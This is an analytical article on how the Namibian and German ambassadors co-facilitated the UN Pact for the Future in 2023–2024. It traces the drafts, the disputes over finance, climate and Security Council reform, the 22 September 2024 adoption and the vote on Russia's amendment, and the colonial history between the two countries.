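# Namibia and Germany as co-facilitators of the UN Pact for the Future, 2023–2024

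## The Summit of the Future and the co-facilitators' task

The Pact for the Future is a non-binding agreement among United Nations member states. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 members have a seat, adopted it on 22 September 2024 in New York, at a meeting of world leaders called the Summit of the Future. The Pact covers development, peace and security, technology, young people and the reform of international institutions. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence, and the Declaration on Future Generations.

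Neville Gertze, Namibia's permanent representative (ambassador) to the UN, and Antje Leendertse, his German counterpart, led the negotiations on the Pact as co-facilitators. Co-facilitators are two ambassadors, usually one from the global North and one from the South, whom the General Assembly's president appoints to run a negotiation and draft its text. The arrangement is routine. In October 2022 alone, the president appointed pairs for talks on tuberculosis, pandemics, disaster risk and counter-terrorism, according to the Assembly's list.

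### Where the Summit came from

In September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, heads of state and government adopted a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on how to "respond to current and future challenges". Guterres answered in 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a Summit of the Future. Gertze and Leendertse (2024) gave a further motive in *Keynote on the Summit of the Future*, a joint speech to students: states had fallen behind on the 2030 Agenda, the development goals they adopted in 2015, and the Summit was a chance to spur them on.

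Member states first had to agree on the ground rules, which UN diplomats call modalities. Another pair, Carolyn Schwalger of New Zealand and Mohamed Al Hassan of Oman, led those talks. The UN General Assembly (2022) announced their appointment in June 2022. The Assembly adopted the rules on 8 September 2022 as resolution 76/307, *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2022). In paragraph 4, states decided that the Summit would adopt a "concise, action-oriented outcome document" called "A Pact for the Future", which they would agree in advance by consensus. Consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote, even if some states do not support every paragraph. In paragraph 16, states asked the Assembly's president to appoint one co-facilitator from a developed country and one from a developing country by 31 October 2022. The pair would hold consultations on the scope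 of the Summit and then negotiations on the outcome document.

Scope took another year. On 1 September 2023 the Assembly adopted decision 77/568, which had begun as a draft called the UN General Assembly's *Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023). It gave the Pact an opening statement, or chapeau, and five chapters:

1. Sustainable development and financing for development
2. International peace and security
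3. Science, technology and innovation and digital cooperation
4. Youth and future generations
5. Transforming global governance

*Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) dates these chapters to the 2022 resolution, but the resolution's text does not contain them.

### Two appointments and three pairs

Accounts differ on when Gertze and Leendertse took up the work. In the United Nations letter *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), dated 27 August, Gertze wrote on behalf of both that they had been appointed "more than a year and a half" earlier. Nangolo Mbumba, Namibia's president at the time, said in *Remarks by His Excellency Dr. Nangolo Mbumba* (2024) that the request to the two countries came in 2023. In a UN General Assembly letter of 10 October 2023, the Assembly's president, Dennis Francis, named both ambassadors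 without mentioning an earlier term.

The first appointment came on 18 October 2022. The two ambassadors cited the president's letter of that date when they wrote to member states on 4 January 2023 (United Nations, 2023), and the Assembly's list gives the same date. That was 22 months before August 2024, so "more than a year and a half" is loose but true. Mbumba's date fits the second appointment, in Francis's letter. Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary, the Assembly's president for the 77th session, which began in September 2022, had asked the pair to lead the early consultations, while Francis asked them to negotiate the Pact itself during the 78th.

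Francis appointed three pairs that day, each with its own text:

| Text | From a developed country | From a developing country |
|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future | Antje Leendertse, Germany | Neville Gertze, Namibia |
| Global Digital Compact | Anna Karin Eneström, Sweden | Chola Milambo, Zambia |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Yoka Brandt, Netherlands | Brian Wallace, Jamaica |

Milambo was new to the process; a year earlier, Eneström's partner had been Claver Gatete of Rwanda. The Compact and the Declaration overlapped heavily with chapters 3 and 4 of the Pact, so the pairs of co-facilitators had to coordinate. States had also agreed to annex the two texts only "if intergovernmentally agreed", so the Pact could be adopted without one or both. The Assembly ruled out parallel meetings to keep the negotiations from conflicting.

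### From consultation to final text

Gertze and Leendertse spent their first months consulting member states, then called everyone to the General Assembly Hall on 14 February 2023 to present a roadmap. According to the United Nations' list of their letters, they held separate meetings that spring for governments and for civil society, on subjects such as the international response to global shocks. After their reappointment they consulted again, this time on the content of the Pact. In their keynote they reported receiving about 660 pages of written contributions from 83 states and groups of states, and almost 400 substantive submissions from civil society.

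The co-facilitators circulated the zero draft, the first full version of the pact, on 26 January 2024. It was 20 pages long. At the first reading, also in January, delegations commented on the draft and proposed changes. Their proposals filled a 242-page compilation, which the co-facilitators took delegations through at the second reading.

The co-facilitators revised the draft after readings by member states, producing four revisions, Rev.1 to Rev.4, between May and September 2024. In a July letter on the UN website (United Nations, 2024), they told delegations that they had based Rev.2 on feedback from the third reading, which ended with a meeting of ambassadors on 27 June. States made proposals and raised objections, but the co-facilitators decided how proposals entered the text.

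When the drafters think a text is close to agreement, they put it under a silence procedure, which means it counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the contested paragraphs. The time allowed varies. In a September 2022 letter to member states, the co-facilitators for the modalities gave delegations until nine the next morning (United Nations, 2022). Rev.3 of the Pact had a week. Rev.4 had only a weekend, because the president of the General Assembly sent it out on Friday 13 September with a deadline of 5 p.m. on Monday (UN General Assembly, 2024). Under this procedure, an unenthusiastic government can let a text pass by doing nothing, unless it wants a change enough to block the text openly.

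The president of the General Assembly took over the text from the co-facilitators for the last step, because the Summit was a meeting of the whole Assembly and he chaired it. On 20 September 2024, two days before the Summit opened, Philemon Yang (2024), the president of the new session, circulated the final Pact and its annexes. He had spent the preceding days meeting with member states, and he urged all of them to join the consensus.

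### What the pen gives and what limits it

The 2023 talks on scope illustrate the co-facilitators' position. On 15 August 2023, Gertze and Leendertse put the third revision of the scope decision under the silence procedure until 6 p.m. on 18 August. The text was detailed and drew on consultations held since April. Most of it met no objection, but states broke silence on six of the elements it listed for the Pact.

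The co-facilitators cut the draft to the five chapter titles and a paragraph of general commitments instead of resuming negotiations on those six points. On 30 August they sent it to the Assembly's president, Kőrösi, with the longer version attached. He supported them and submitted the short text as his own draft decision (Kőrösi, 2023). Two days later the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

Several delegations then politely complained. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *99th plenary meeting* (2023), Cuba's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77 (G77), a negotiating coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The delegate called the decision a general text with "no substance whatever in the chapeau and chapters", but at least "a minimum common ground". Bangladesh's delegate regretted that nobody had consulted the membership after the silence procedure was broken and that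 states had received "a very different version straight for action", and feared losing five months of gains. Pakistan's delegate noted that the co-facilitators' letter had left out three points on peace and security to which no state had objected: the root causes of conflicts, confidence-building measures and full adherence to the UN Charter.

Gertze, speaking for both co-facilitators, had by then read the unopposed elements into the record, including the three that Pakistan missed. He also recommended that the zero draft of the Pact build on the areas of broad consensus. The detailed text therefore lost its formal standing but could still guide the next round. Six weeks later, Francis chose the same two people to lead that round.

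The co-facilitators choose which proposals to take up, and reducing 660 pages to 20 requires many such choices. They also set the timetable, and once silence has been broken they can decide on the next text without consulting everyone first. Russia made the harshest case against this on the day of adoption. Its delegate, Sergey Vershinin, told the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) that the coordinators "unilaterally decided what and in what form should be included", and that delegations had never sat at one table to negotiate the Pact by section and paragraph. His broader claim, that there had been essentially no intergovernmental negotiations, is hard to reconcile with three readings and a 242-page compilation of states' proposals. His complaint about who decided is stronger, since the co-facilitators did write each revision themselves.

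But their mandate fixed the title and chapters and required consensus, and any government could object to a draft by breaking silence. On some subjects, other people drafted the text. The ambassadors of Austria and Kuwait chaired separate negotiations on reform of the Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security. When they sent in their text on 23 August 2024, Gertze and Leendertse put it into Rev.3 and adjusted their own wording elsewhere to avoid repetition.

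The co-facilitators also had to remain neutral. Gertze described the job as "tabling drafts, listening to the room and exploring landing zones", and Leendertse told the same students that the two of them were the wrong people to ask what the Summit would deliver, because they had to be neutral. She then listed ideas from their zero draft, including a regular summit bringing together leading UN bodies, the G20 group of large economies and the international financial institutions. Even as neutral drafters, they had to propose the first text for delegations to debate.

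### A former colony and its former ruler

Resolution 76/307 called for one developed and one developing country, and Francis mentioned only gender balance and geographical representation when he made his appointments. The choice of Namibia and Germany drew attention because of their colonial history. Germany ruled Namibia, then South West Africa, from 1884 to 1915. Between 1904 and 1908, its colonial forces killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people, some by direct violence and others by starvation in concentration camps or in the desert, where troops had driven them. Historians widely regard the killings as the first genocide of the twentieth century, according to Namibian Sun's *Namibia expects formal apology from Germany for genocide, Ashipala-Musavyi says*.

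The two governments have negotiated over the genocide since 2015. In May 2021 their negotiators initialled but did not sign a Joint Declaration. Germany acknowledged the genocide in principle and offered money, which it framed as development support. Many descendants of the victims objected that the talks had excluded them and that the money was not reparations. The declaration was still unsigned when Gertze and Leendertse began their work, and in March 2026 the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany and Namibia* (2026) still described the negotiations as ongoing.

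NAMPA's *Namibia and Germany's shared history does not hinder Pact of the Future* (2024) reported that Mbumba acknowledged the complexity of the shared history but said it had not hindered the joint work. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, likewise told the Assembly that the two countries had "managed to work together as friends". At a reception the next evening, he spoke of partners with "different goals, different stories, but common principles", and joked that the ambassadors were so in sync that even their names rhymed (*Speech by Olaf Scholz, Chancellor of the Federal Republic of Germany*, 2024). These remarks were celebratory, and the speakers had good reason to be pleased. Scholz did not mention the genocide at the reception, where he also asked for votes for a German seat on the Security Council.

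At a press briefing in Windhoek on 17 October 2024, Mbumba said that he and Scholz had discussed the Joint Declaration in Hamburg that month, and that both wanted to resolve the issue in the interests of the affected communities and of Namibians at large. He also mentioned letters "from different quarters" that questioned Namibia's role in the Summit and the Pact. He replied that Namibia had not negotiated anything legally binding, which suggests that the letter-writers worried about new obligations at least as much as about partnering with Germany.

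In early December 2026 the Namibian government said the genocide talks were in their concluding technical and legal phase, according to Namibian Sun's *Genocide deal enters 'final stretch'* (2026). Windhoek Observer reported a plan to invite the German president to apologise in parliament (*Namibia to invite German president to apologise for genocide in parliament*). *Push to fast-track N$20bn genocide deal* (van der Walt, 2026) reported in November that some representatives of the affected communities want the revised declaration signed quickly. Others reject the talks, among them the Okandjoze Chiefs Assembly for Genocide. In June it demanded 17 trillion Namibian dollars (N$), 850 times the N$20 billion in van der Walt's headline, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026).

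## The drafting rounds and disputes over the Pact's text

The Pact went through seven versions in 2024. The co-facilitators had hoped to finish the text by early August, but states were still objecting in the week before the Summit.

| Version | Date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 26 January | Delegations went through it in two readings |
| Rev.1 | 14 May | Third reading, 28 May to 27 June |
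| Rev.2 | 17 July | Closed consultations from 29 July |
| Rev.3 | 27 August | States broke silence |
| Rev.4 | 13 September | Silence deadline of 16 September, then another revision |
| Rev.5 | Mid-September | The Like-Minded Group broke silence |
| Final text | 20 September | The Assembly adopted it on 22 September |

### From paragraphs to actions

The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) was a conventional UN text of 148 numbered paragraphs. Gertze and Leendertse presented it on 29 January, according to *2024 Summit of the Future* (2024), a fact sheet from the civil society monitoring project Global Policy Watch. Delegations made preliminary comments at the presentation. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, or IISD (2024), which reports on UN negotiations, gave 6 February as the planned start of the first reading.

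The second reading ended on 3 April. On 16 April the co-facilitators met the ambassadors, who broadly agreed that the Pact should be strategic, ambitious and suitable for heads of state and government. Gertze and Leendertse then made heavy cuts. In the letter accompanying Rev.1, they told delegations that they had streamlined the compilation of proposals and tried to avoid "reaffirmations", passages in which states repeat earlier promises.

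The co-facilitators also restructured the text in Rev.1, the second version of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). They turned the paragraphs into actions, each a one-sentence promise beginning "We will" and followed by a list of steps. IISD (2024) counted 52 actions.

The co-facilitators changed the rules for the third reading. To foster compromise, they stopped attributing proposals to individual delegations, so outsiders can rarely tell which government asked for which change after May. They also took no written submissions and encouraged states to speak through groups, giving each group five minutes for general comments and each individual state three. Delegations then went through the chapters one at a time, starting with peace and security, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's later claim that nobody had negotiated the text section by section.

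Rev.2, the third version of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), ran to 30 pages, ten more than Rev.1 (IISD, 2024). It had 58 actions, including new ones on hunger, maritime security and compliance with the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The co-facilitators replaced "We agree to" with the firmer "We decide to" before each list of steps. In their United Nations letter of 17 July, they said they would not consider new issues, new actions or "digressions into details".

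### The last four weeks

Rev.3 came out on 27 August, about three weeks after the co-facilitators' target date, and the Pact went under silence for the first time that day. The draft had 60 actions and included many of delegations' bridging proposals from the summer. Also that day, the Assembly's president announced that Thomas Zahneisen, Germany's deputy permanent representative, would work with Gertze to finish the negotiations until Leendertse resumed her duties. The United Nations letter didn't give a reason for her absence or a date for her return. Zahneisen stood in for Leendertse without taking her title, and Yang (2024) still named her as Gertze's fellow co-facilitator when sending out Rev.4 on 13 September.

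States broke silence on Rev.3. According to IISD (2024), which did not name the governments that objected, civil society groups learned of this at an online briefing on 5 September. States had already broken silence on the Pact's annexes, objecting to the Global Digital Compact in July and to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration on Future Generations in August. On 9 September, the Declaration's co-facilitators acknowledged that they could not get consensus on several paragraphs. Francis left the Declaration for Yang to finish because agreements on the Pact might also change the Declaration's wording.

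In a letter quoted by IISD (2024), the co-facilitators described Rev.4 as their "best possible effort to bridge the different views". Surasky (2024), in *Pact for the Future Rev.4*, found the heaviest rewording in the passages on international financial institutions and the environment, which suggests that the objections to Rev.3 were concentrated there. Rev.4 did not settle the text, since a fifth revision followed within days.

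The objection to Rev.5 is the best documented. Pakistan broke silence for the Like-Minded Group, according to Global Policy Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024). The group's 16 members included China, Russia, Iran, Egypt, Cuba and Algeria. Its ambassadors had met both co-facilitators earlier in the year to set out their common priorities, as Radio Pakistan's *Munir chairs meeting of Like Minded Group in New York* reported. They now objected to three paragraphs:

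- Paragraph 20, on common but differentiated responsibilities
- Paragraph 78(b), on restructuring sovereign debt
- Paragraph 80, on development and climate finance

All three concern what rich countries owe poorer ones. A few days later Russia, a member of the group, brought the Summit an amendment on domestic jurisdiction, which none of the three covers.

The final text had 56 actions. Between the headings in Rev.2 and the final list in Mwangi and colleagues, separate actions on climate and security, intellectual property rights and environmental agreements disappeared, and two actions on technology became one. Security Council reform went from a heading with no text to three actions. Mwangi and colleagues remarked that the last rounds took place behind closed doors and that the public saw the result only on the eve of the Summit.

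### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The dispute over paragraph 20 involved principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. Under this principle, all states share responsibility for the global environment, but developed countries bear more of it because they have put more pressure on the environment and have more money and technology.

Developing countries wanted the Pact to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to sustainable development as a whole. Many developed countries argued that it belonged only in passages on climate action, Global Policy Watch reported. A broader reading would help poorer states claim finance and technology in any negotiation on development, which explains why both sides fought over half a sentence. Each side can cite Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, which starts from damage to the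 environment but also mentions the responsibility of developed countries in the "pursuit of sustainable development".

The co-facilitators went back and forth:

- **Zero draft:** states reaffirm all the Rio principles, "including, inter alia, the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities".
- **Rev.1:** states reaffirm "all the principles of the Rio Declaration". The text names the contested principle only in the action on climate change.
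- **Rev.2:** the general paragraph names it again.

The Like-Minded Group evidently still got less than it wanted in Rev.5. In the adopted paragraph 20, states reaffirm the principle by name as one of the Rio principles, outside the passage on climate. The group's late objection succeeded on this point, and developed countries accepted language close to what the co-facilitators had proposed in January.

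### Sovereign debt and development finance

A government that cannot repay its loans has no bankruptcy court to turn to, so it has to negotiate with each group of creditors, often for years. Developing countries wanted the UN to have a say in fixing this. They also wanted more power in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where votes depend largely on financial contributions. Brazil's president told the Assembly that African countries borrow at rates up to eight times Germany's, and said nothing would change until developing countries had a larger role in managing the two institutions. The United States also spoke in favor of reform, but described it as work under way in the development banks and other institutions.

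The co-facilitators began with a fairly bold proposal on debt. The zero draft had states encourage a "comprehensive review of the sovereign debt architecture" and expect recommendations by 2025. Rev.1 had them ask the Secretary-General to start an "independent review" together with the IMF, under an action heading that promised "timely, coordinated and fair debt restructuring and debt relief". Rev.2 dropped that promise from the heading, which now committed states only to ensuring that countries "can borrow sustainably to invest in their long-term development". The final heading has the same wording.

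The text on taxation changed in a similar way. Under Rev.1, states would explore a "global minimum-level of taxation on high net-worth individuals". Rev.2 changed this to exploring "international cooperation" on taxing such people, "in the appropriate fora".

Barbara Adams of Global Policy Forum, which monitors UN negotiations, complained in Global Policy Watch that the Pact had "barely scratched the surface of global economic governance". She thought that states had, if anything, endorsed the rule of "one dollar, one vote". She has a point, because states asked for a stronger voice inside the IMF and the World Bank but did not challenge weighted voting itself. Gertze and Leendertse had already written into the zero draft that the UN's role in economic governance must fully respect "existing governance mechanisms and mandates" outside the organisation, so late compromise did not cause this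 weakness. That limit stayed in every later version whose wording is known.

### One sentence from January to September

The wording of the Secretary-General's proposal for a regular summit with the heads of the financial institutions changed in small steps. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators wrote, "We welcome the Secretary-General's decision to convene a biennial summit". The summit would bring together the G20, the members of the UN's Economic and Social Council, the Secretary-General and the heads of the financial institutions to work towards "a stronger and fairer international financial architecture".

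In Rev.1 the co-facilitators changed the "decision" to an "initiative", which sounds less settled. They removed the G20 and the Economic and Social Council from the sentence and added that states "stress the importance of inclusive participation". They also narrowed the summit's purpose from a fairer system to coordination, so that it would now "strengthen existing and establish more systematic links" between the UN and the financial institutions. In Rev.2 they changed little beyond adding "and coordination" after "links".

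The verb changed only after July. Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that focuses on developing countries, quoted the adopted sentence as "We note with appreciation the initiative to convene a biennial summit". In UN usage, states "welcome" a plan to express support and "note" it to acknowledge that it exists, while "with appreciation" adds some politeness. The new sentence was therefore easier for a government that disliked the idea to accept.

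Despite the weaker verb, the Secretary-General hosted the first biennial summit on 24 September 2025. The United Nations (2025) announced it as acting on a "key commitment" in the Pact, which overstated the agreement because states had only noted the proposal. Another United Nations page on the event used the agreed phrase. The more lasting loss was probably in Rev.1, which dropped a fairer financial system as the summit's stated purpose.

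### Climate and security

The co-facilitators' proposal on climate and security was dropped entirely. In paragraph 69 of the zero draft, states would recognise that climate impacts "can multiply risks that fuel conflict" and urge the Security Council to address those risks in the mandates of peace operations, the missions the UN sends to countries in or after conflict.

The Group of Friends on Climate and Security, a coalition of 66 countries, wanted the Pact to link climate change to security. *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* (Farand, 2024) reported that this mattered most to small island states and to many African countries, where climate change threatens food supplies. Russia, Turkey, Brazil and India opposed it. They argued that treating climate change as a security matter could justify interference in a country's affairs and distract from the main causes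 of conflict. They thought the UN's climate convention should deal with climate and the Security Council with security.

Opponents worried about interference because the Council can impose sanctions and send troops. Russia had already vetoed a Council resolution on climate risks in 2021. But the zero draft only had states urge the Council to address climate "where relevant", in the mandates of peace operations and in discussions of countries or regions already on its agenda. Benjamin Pohl of the think tank Adelphi told Farand that the sovereignty argument was "a red herring" and the quarrel "symbolic politics". Supporters also have less backing from research than one might expect. Some researchers describe the influence of climate on conflict as "relatively weak", though they expect hunger and other climate impacts to worsen existing risks.

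The co-facilitators weakened the text on climate change and security in stages. Rev.1 gave the subject its own action and named the Security Council among the bodies that should respond. Rev.2 kept the action but removed the Council's name, leaving only "relevant United Nations' intergovernmental organs". The final text dropped the action and every mention of climate change in the chapter on peace and security.

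The supporters of the climate paragraph got nothing new in exchange for losing it. Farand writes that countries agreed "instead" to adapt peace operations to "existing challenges and new realities", but that commitment had appeared alongside the climate action, in much the same words, since Rev.1.

### Security Council reform

For seven months the Pact had no text on Security Council reform, the subject many governments cared about most. In the zero draft and Rev.1, Gertze and Leendertse left a bracketed heading and a note promising "initial language on this issue in June 2024". They missed that date, and in Rev.2 they promised the language "as soon as possible", in light of talks elsewhere.

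Those talks, led by the ambassadors of Austria and Kuwait, supplied the text for Rev.3. Gertze and Leendertse adjusted two actions to avoid overlap with that text. One was Action 14, on protecting civilians. The overlap was probably its appeal in Rev.2 to the Security Council's five permanent members not to veto measures to stop genocide and other mass crimes.

The arrangement also spared the German co-facilitator an awkward task, because Germany is a candidate for a permanent seat on an enlarged Security Council. The United States repeated its support for a permanent German seat at the Summit.

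Governments disagreed widely on Security Council reform. Uganda restated the common African demand for two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as other permanent members have one, and two more non-permanent seats. The United States backed two permanent African seats, permanent representation for Latin America and the Caribbean, and a rotating seat for small island states. Finland proposed adding five permanent members and abolishing all vetoes.

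The final text has three actions on the Security Council. States recognise an "urgent need" to make it more representative, effective and accountable. They promise to step up the separate negotiations "without delay" and to strengthen the Council's response to threats to peace. Under the first action, they also set out principles, including that the Council should grow and that redress for Africa should come first. They agree only to intensify the search for agreement on new permanent seats and the future of the veto. The Pact could not have changed the Council by itself, because that requires an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of member states must ratify, including all five permanent members.

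### Whether compromise emptied the text

After reviewing the revisions, Global Policy Watch concluded that "high ambition proved difficult to sustain". The changes on finance and climate security support this, as do smaller edits. The zero draft would have committed states to "halving violent death rates in all societies by 2030". Rev.1 removed the figure and made reducing violent deaths part of voluntary national strategies. Its action on climate also omitted a promise to set a deadline for ending fossil fuel subsidies. Gender equality, an "essential prerequisite" for the development goals in Rev.2, became a "crucial contribution" in the final heading.

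The Security Council text is the main evidence against the complaint. It went from a blank space to three actions, and states set out in unusual detail what an enlarged Council should look like. But they could be detailed where they agreed on direction, and they put off the questions that would have meant someone losing power. The text gives states a better plan for negotiating than they had before, but it does not bring a new seat much closer.

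Other wording became firmer during negotiation. Compliance with the International Court of Justice changed from a "commitment" in Rev.2 to an "obligation" in the final text, where states also promise to uphold the court's mandate. After Rev.2, the opening of the chapter on peace and security also gained a reference to "violations of the purposes and principles of the Charter". This addition was pointed because Russia's war in Ukraine was in its third year and the text needed Russia's consent.

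## The adoption on 22 September 2024 and its reception

The Summit of the Future opened at 9.25 on a Sunday morning. The General Assembly had before it the Pact with its annexes and an amendment from Russia and five other states. Yang, who was chairing, conceded that no internationally agreed document is perfect and urged every state to support the Pact, then gave the floor to Russia.

### Amendment A/79/L.3

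The amendment, in the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), is a single paragraph dated 20 September and sponsored by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. In the first half, states would reaffirm that governments make the UN's decisions and that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". That phrase comes from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, so any member would have found it awkward to oppose.

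The second half went further, having states ask the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN, its funds and its programmes respected this limit, and whether they duplicated each other's work, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact". He would bring proposals on duplication to the Assembly's next session. A government that resented the UN's human rights work could have used such an evaluation against it, and Russia listed the UN human rights office among its objections that morning.

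Vershinin, Russia's delegate, asked Yang to let delegations keep negotiating instead of adopting the Pact, and introduced the amendment only in case the Assembly went ahead. He blamed the coordinators rather than Yang, who he said had inherited the problem and run out of time. In his account, the coordinators had written in provisions dictated mainly by Western countries.

### How the Assembly avoided a vote on it

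The delegate of the Republic of the Congo spoke next, on a point of order. On behalf of the African Group, which his country was chairing, he proposed that the Assembly take no decision on the amendment.

Yang treated this as a motion under rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which lets any representative move to adjourn the debate on an item. Two more may speak for the motion and two against, and the Assembly then votes on it immediately. If the motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without voting on its content. This suited governments that wanted to save the Pact but often invoke non-interference themselves, because they could stop the amendment without voting against words from the Charter.

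Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion. Mexico's delegate said that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations, so neither delegations nor facilitators had been able to consider it properly. He added that Mexico would have liked amendments of its own but thought the draft was the best possible result. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that the substance had come up in the negotiations and "was never taken into account". Both accounts can be right, because the sponsors' wording was two days old but several delegations had long demanded non-interference. Mexico's reply is therefore a better answer to the amendment than to Russia's complaint that the coordinators had "unilaterally decided" what went into the Pact.

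Under the Summit's ground rules, states were to agree the Pact in advance by consensus. Venezuela suggested asking the UN's lawyers what "agreed in advance" meant. Belarus asked the Assembly to consider the amendment on its merits. Yang put the motion to the vote.

| Vote on the motion | States |
|---|---|
| For | 143, including Namibia and Germany |
| Against | 7: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria |
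| Abstaining | 15: Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Thailand |
| Not voting | 28 |

The last figure is in *Vote by UN General Assembly on motion for no action* (Ultes, 2024), a summary for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Venezuela, which had just argued against the motion, is one of the 28.

The 143 votes were for taking no action on the amendment, though they are easy to misreport as votes for the Pact. The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's otherwise careful *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) says that 143 countries voted against it. The motion was proposed by Congo, which the UN General Assembly record lists separately from its larger neighbour, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The latter is often credited with the motion by mistake.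 Both countries voted for it.

Most of Russia's usual partners did not vote with it. Of the 16 members of the Like-Minded Group, only Iran, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in voting against the motion. Seven abstained, including China and Pakistan, while Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe voted for it.

After the vote, a Secretariat official read out the Pact's expected costs. One set of requests would require $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025, and the official could not yet estimate the cost of several others. Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. No state, including Russia, objected or asked for a vote, and the Assembly adopted the Pact as resolution 79/1.

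The adoption met the UN's usual test for consensus. But the objectors had the better argument on whether states had reached it "in advance", since the Like-Minded Group had broken silence on Rev.5 only days before and Russia was still objecting when the meeting began.

### Who stepped back from the text

States could not explain their positions at the adoption itself, only in their national speeches at the Summit or in a debate on 7 October, which the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records. In that debate, several dissociated themselves from the Pact or parts of it, meaning they did not consider themselves part of the consensus on those texts.

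| State | What it rejected |
|---|---|
| Argentina | The Pact and both annexes |
| Russia | The Pact and the Global Digital Compact, especially certain provisions |
| Syria | Three paragraphs, which it said gave new mandates to the UN's human rights office and its Commission on the Status of Women |
| Venezuela | Paragraphs 38 and 74(a), and any others that conflict with its foreign policy and lack consensus |
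| Türkiye | References to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea |
| Hungary | Passages on migration |
| Israel | Language on "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions |
| Nicaragua | Any implementation that would violate its sovereignty or laws |

Argentina went furthest, for reasons very different from Russia's. Its foreign minister, Diana Mondino, had told the Summit that many points in the Pact and its annexes were "retrogressive with respect to Argentina's new agenda", according to Argentina's Foreign Ministry. She explained that the talks had begun under a previous government and were well advanced when Javier Milei's government took over. On 7 October, Argentina's delegate cited Milei's "ideas of freedom". Argentina had no recorded vote on the no-action motion.

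Russia's objections were narrower than its speech on 22 September had suggested. They concerned provisions on nuclear disarmament, the role of non-governmental organisations and funding for the human rights office. Russia accepted the Declaration on Future Generations in full and cited it as proof that consensus was possible.

Other states shared Russia's complaint about how the pact was negotiated but did not adopt its tactics. Pakistan, speaking for the Like-Minded Group, said the group had consistently asked for line-by-line negotiation and that successive drafts from co-facilitators "should not set a precedent". South Africa, by contrast, described the talks as intensive and transparent, and said everyone had a chance to be heard. Gertze, by then speaking only for Namibia, regretted that "consensus was not fully reached on some highly sensitive issues".

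### What the Pact binds states to

Governments that rarely agree shared the view that the Pact is not legally binding. The United States said that the Pact and its annexes neither create nor change any rights or obligations under international law. Iran called them non-binding and voluntary, and Vershinin had already dismissed the Pact as "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". Switzerland, which supported the Pact, pointed out that it contains no reforms already decided on and only gives states an impetus to start.

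States had reason to dissociate themselves from a non-binding text because UN negotiators routinely reuse wording that states have accepted before and cite it as an argument in later negotiations. Russia insisted that the contested passages "must not automatically be transferred" to other UN documents. Austria joined the consensus but put on record that the Pact's language on disarmament was not agreed language for future talks.

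The United States did not dissociate itself from anything, but its reservations were as broad as some of the dissociations. It said that the Pact could not bind the IMF or the World Bank and that sovereign debt was outside the UN's mandate. It also disagreed with some of what the Pact said about the laws of war.

States also began to disagree about what they had adopted. China said the Pact reaffirms common but differentiated responsibilities "across all areas of development". The European Union said the principle applies "in the strict context of climate action". The same dispute, over paragraph 20, had held up Rev.5, and each side could evidently still read the final wording its own way.

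Supporters of the Pact also regretted parts of the final text. Austria, Egypt and South Africa thought the language on nuclear disarmament too weak, and South Africa blamed the nuclear-armed states. The European Union, Canada, Australia and Switzerland regretted the removal of the action linking climate and security. Switzerland said that the vast majority of states had accepted it after the last silence procedure. If so, a minority had it removed, which tends to happen when a text must be agreed by consensus.

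### Did Namibia's role win African support?

The vote on the motion provides little evidence for a German information site's claim that Germany's partnership with Namibia helped win African support for the Pact. Of the 54 African states, 42 (78 percent) voted for the motion, compared with 101 (73 percent) of the other 139 UN members. Sudan voted against it and Algeria abstained. The other ten African states have no recorded vote. They include Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, whose military governments have moved closer to Russia.

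African states stood out more for proposing the motion as a group than for how they voted. Congo's delegate congratulated the co-facilitators without naming Namibia or Germany, but said the group "strongly supports" Yang's leadership. Yang is from Cameroon, which also spoke for the motion. African governments also had reason to protect the text. The Pact puts redress for Africa first in Security Council reform and promises developing countries a stronger voice in the international financial institutions, and an amendment from the floor could have reopened all of it.

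The best evidence for the claim came from South Africa, which on 7 October praised the "strong African leadership" behind the outcome, "including the final adoption". This praise could refer to Gertze, but equally to Yang, Congo or Zambia's Milambo, who co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact.

Namibia's role probably made the Pact harder to portray as a Western project. Vershinin had predicted that the West would "hide behind the back of the global South", and minutes later the African Group moved to stop Russia's amendment. But an African co-facilitator paired with another Western country would have offered the same advantage. African delegates did not connect their support to Germany in either debate.

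### Reactions in Germany and Namibia

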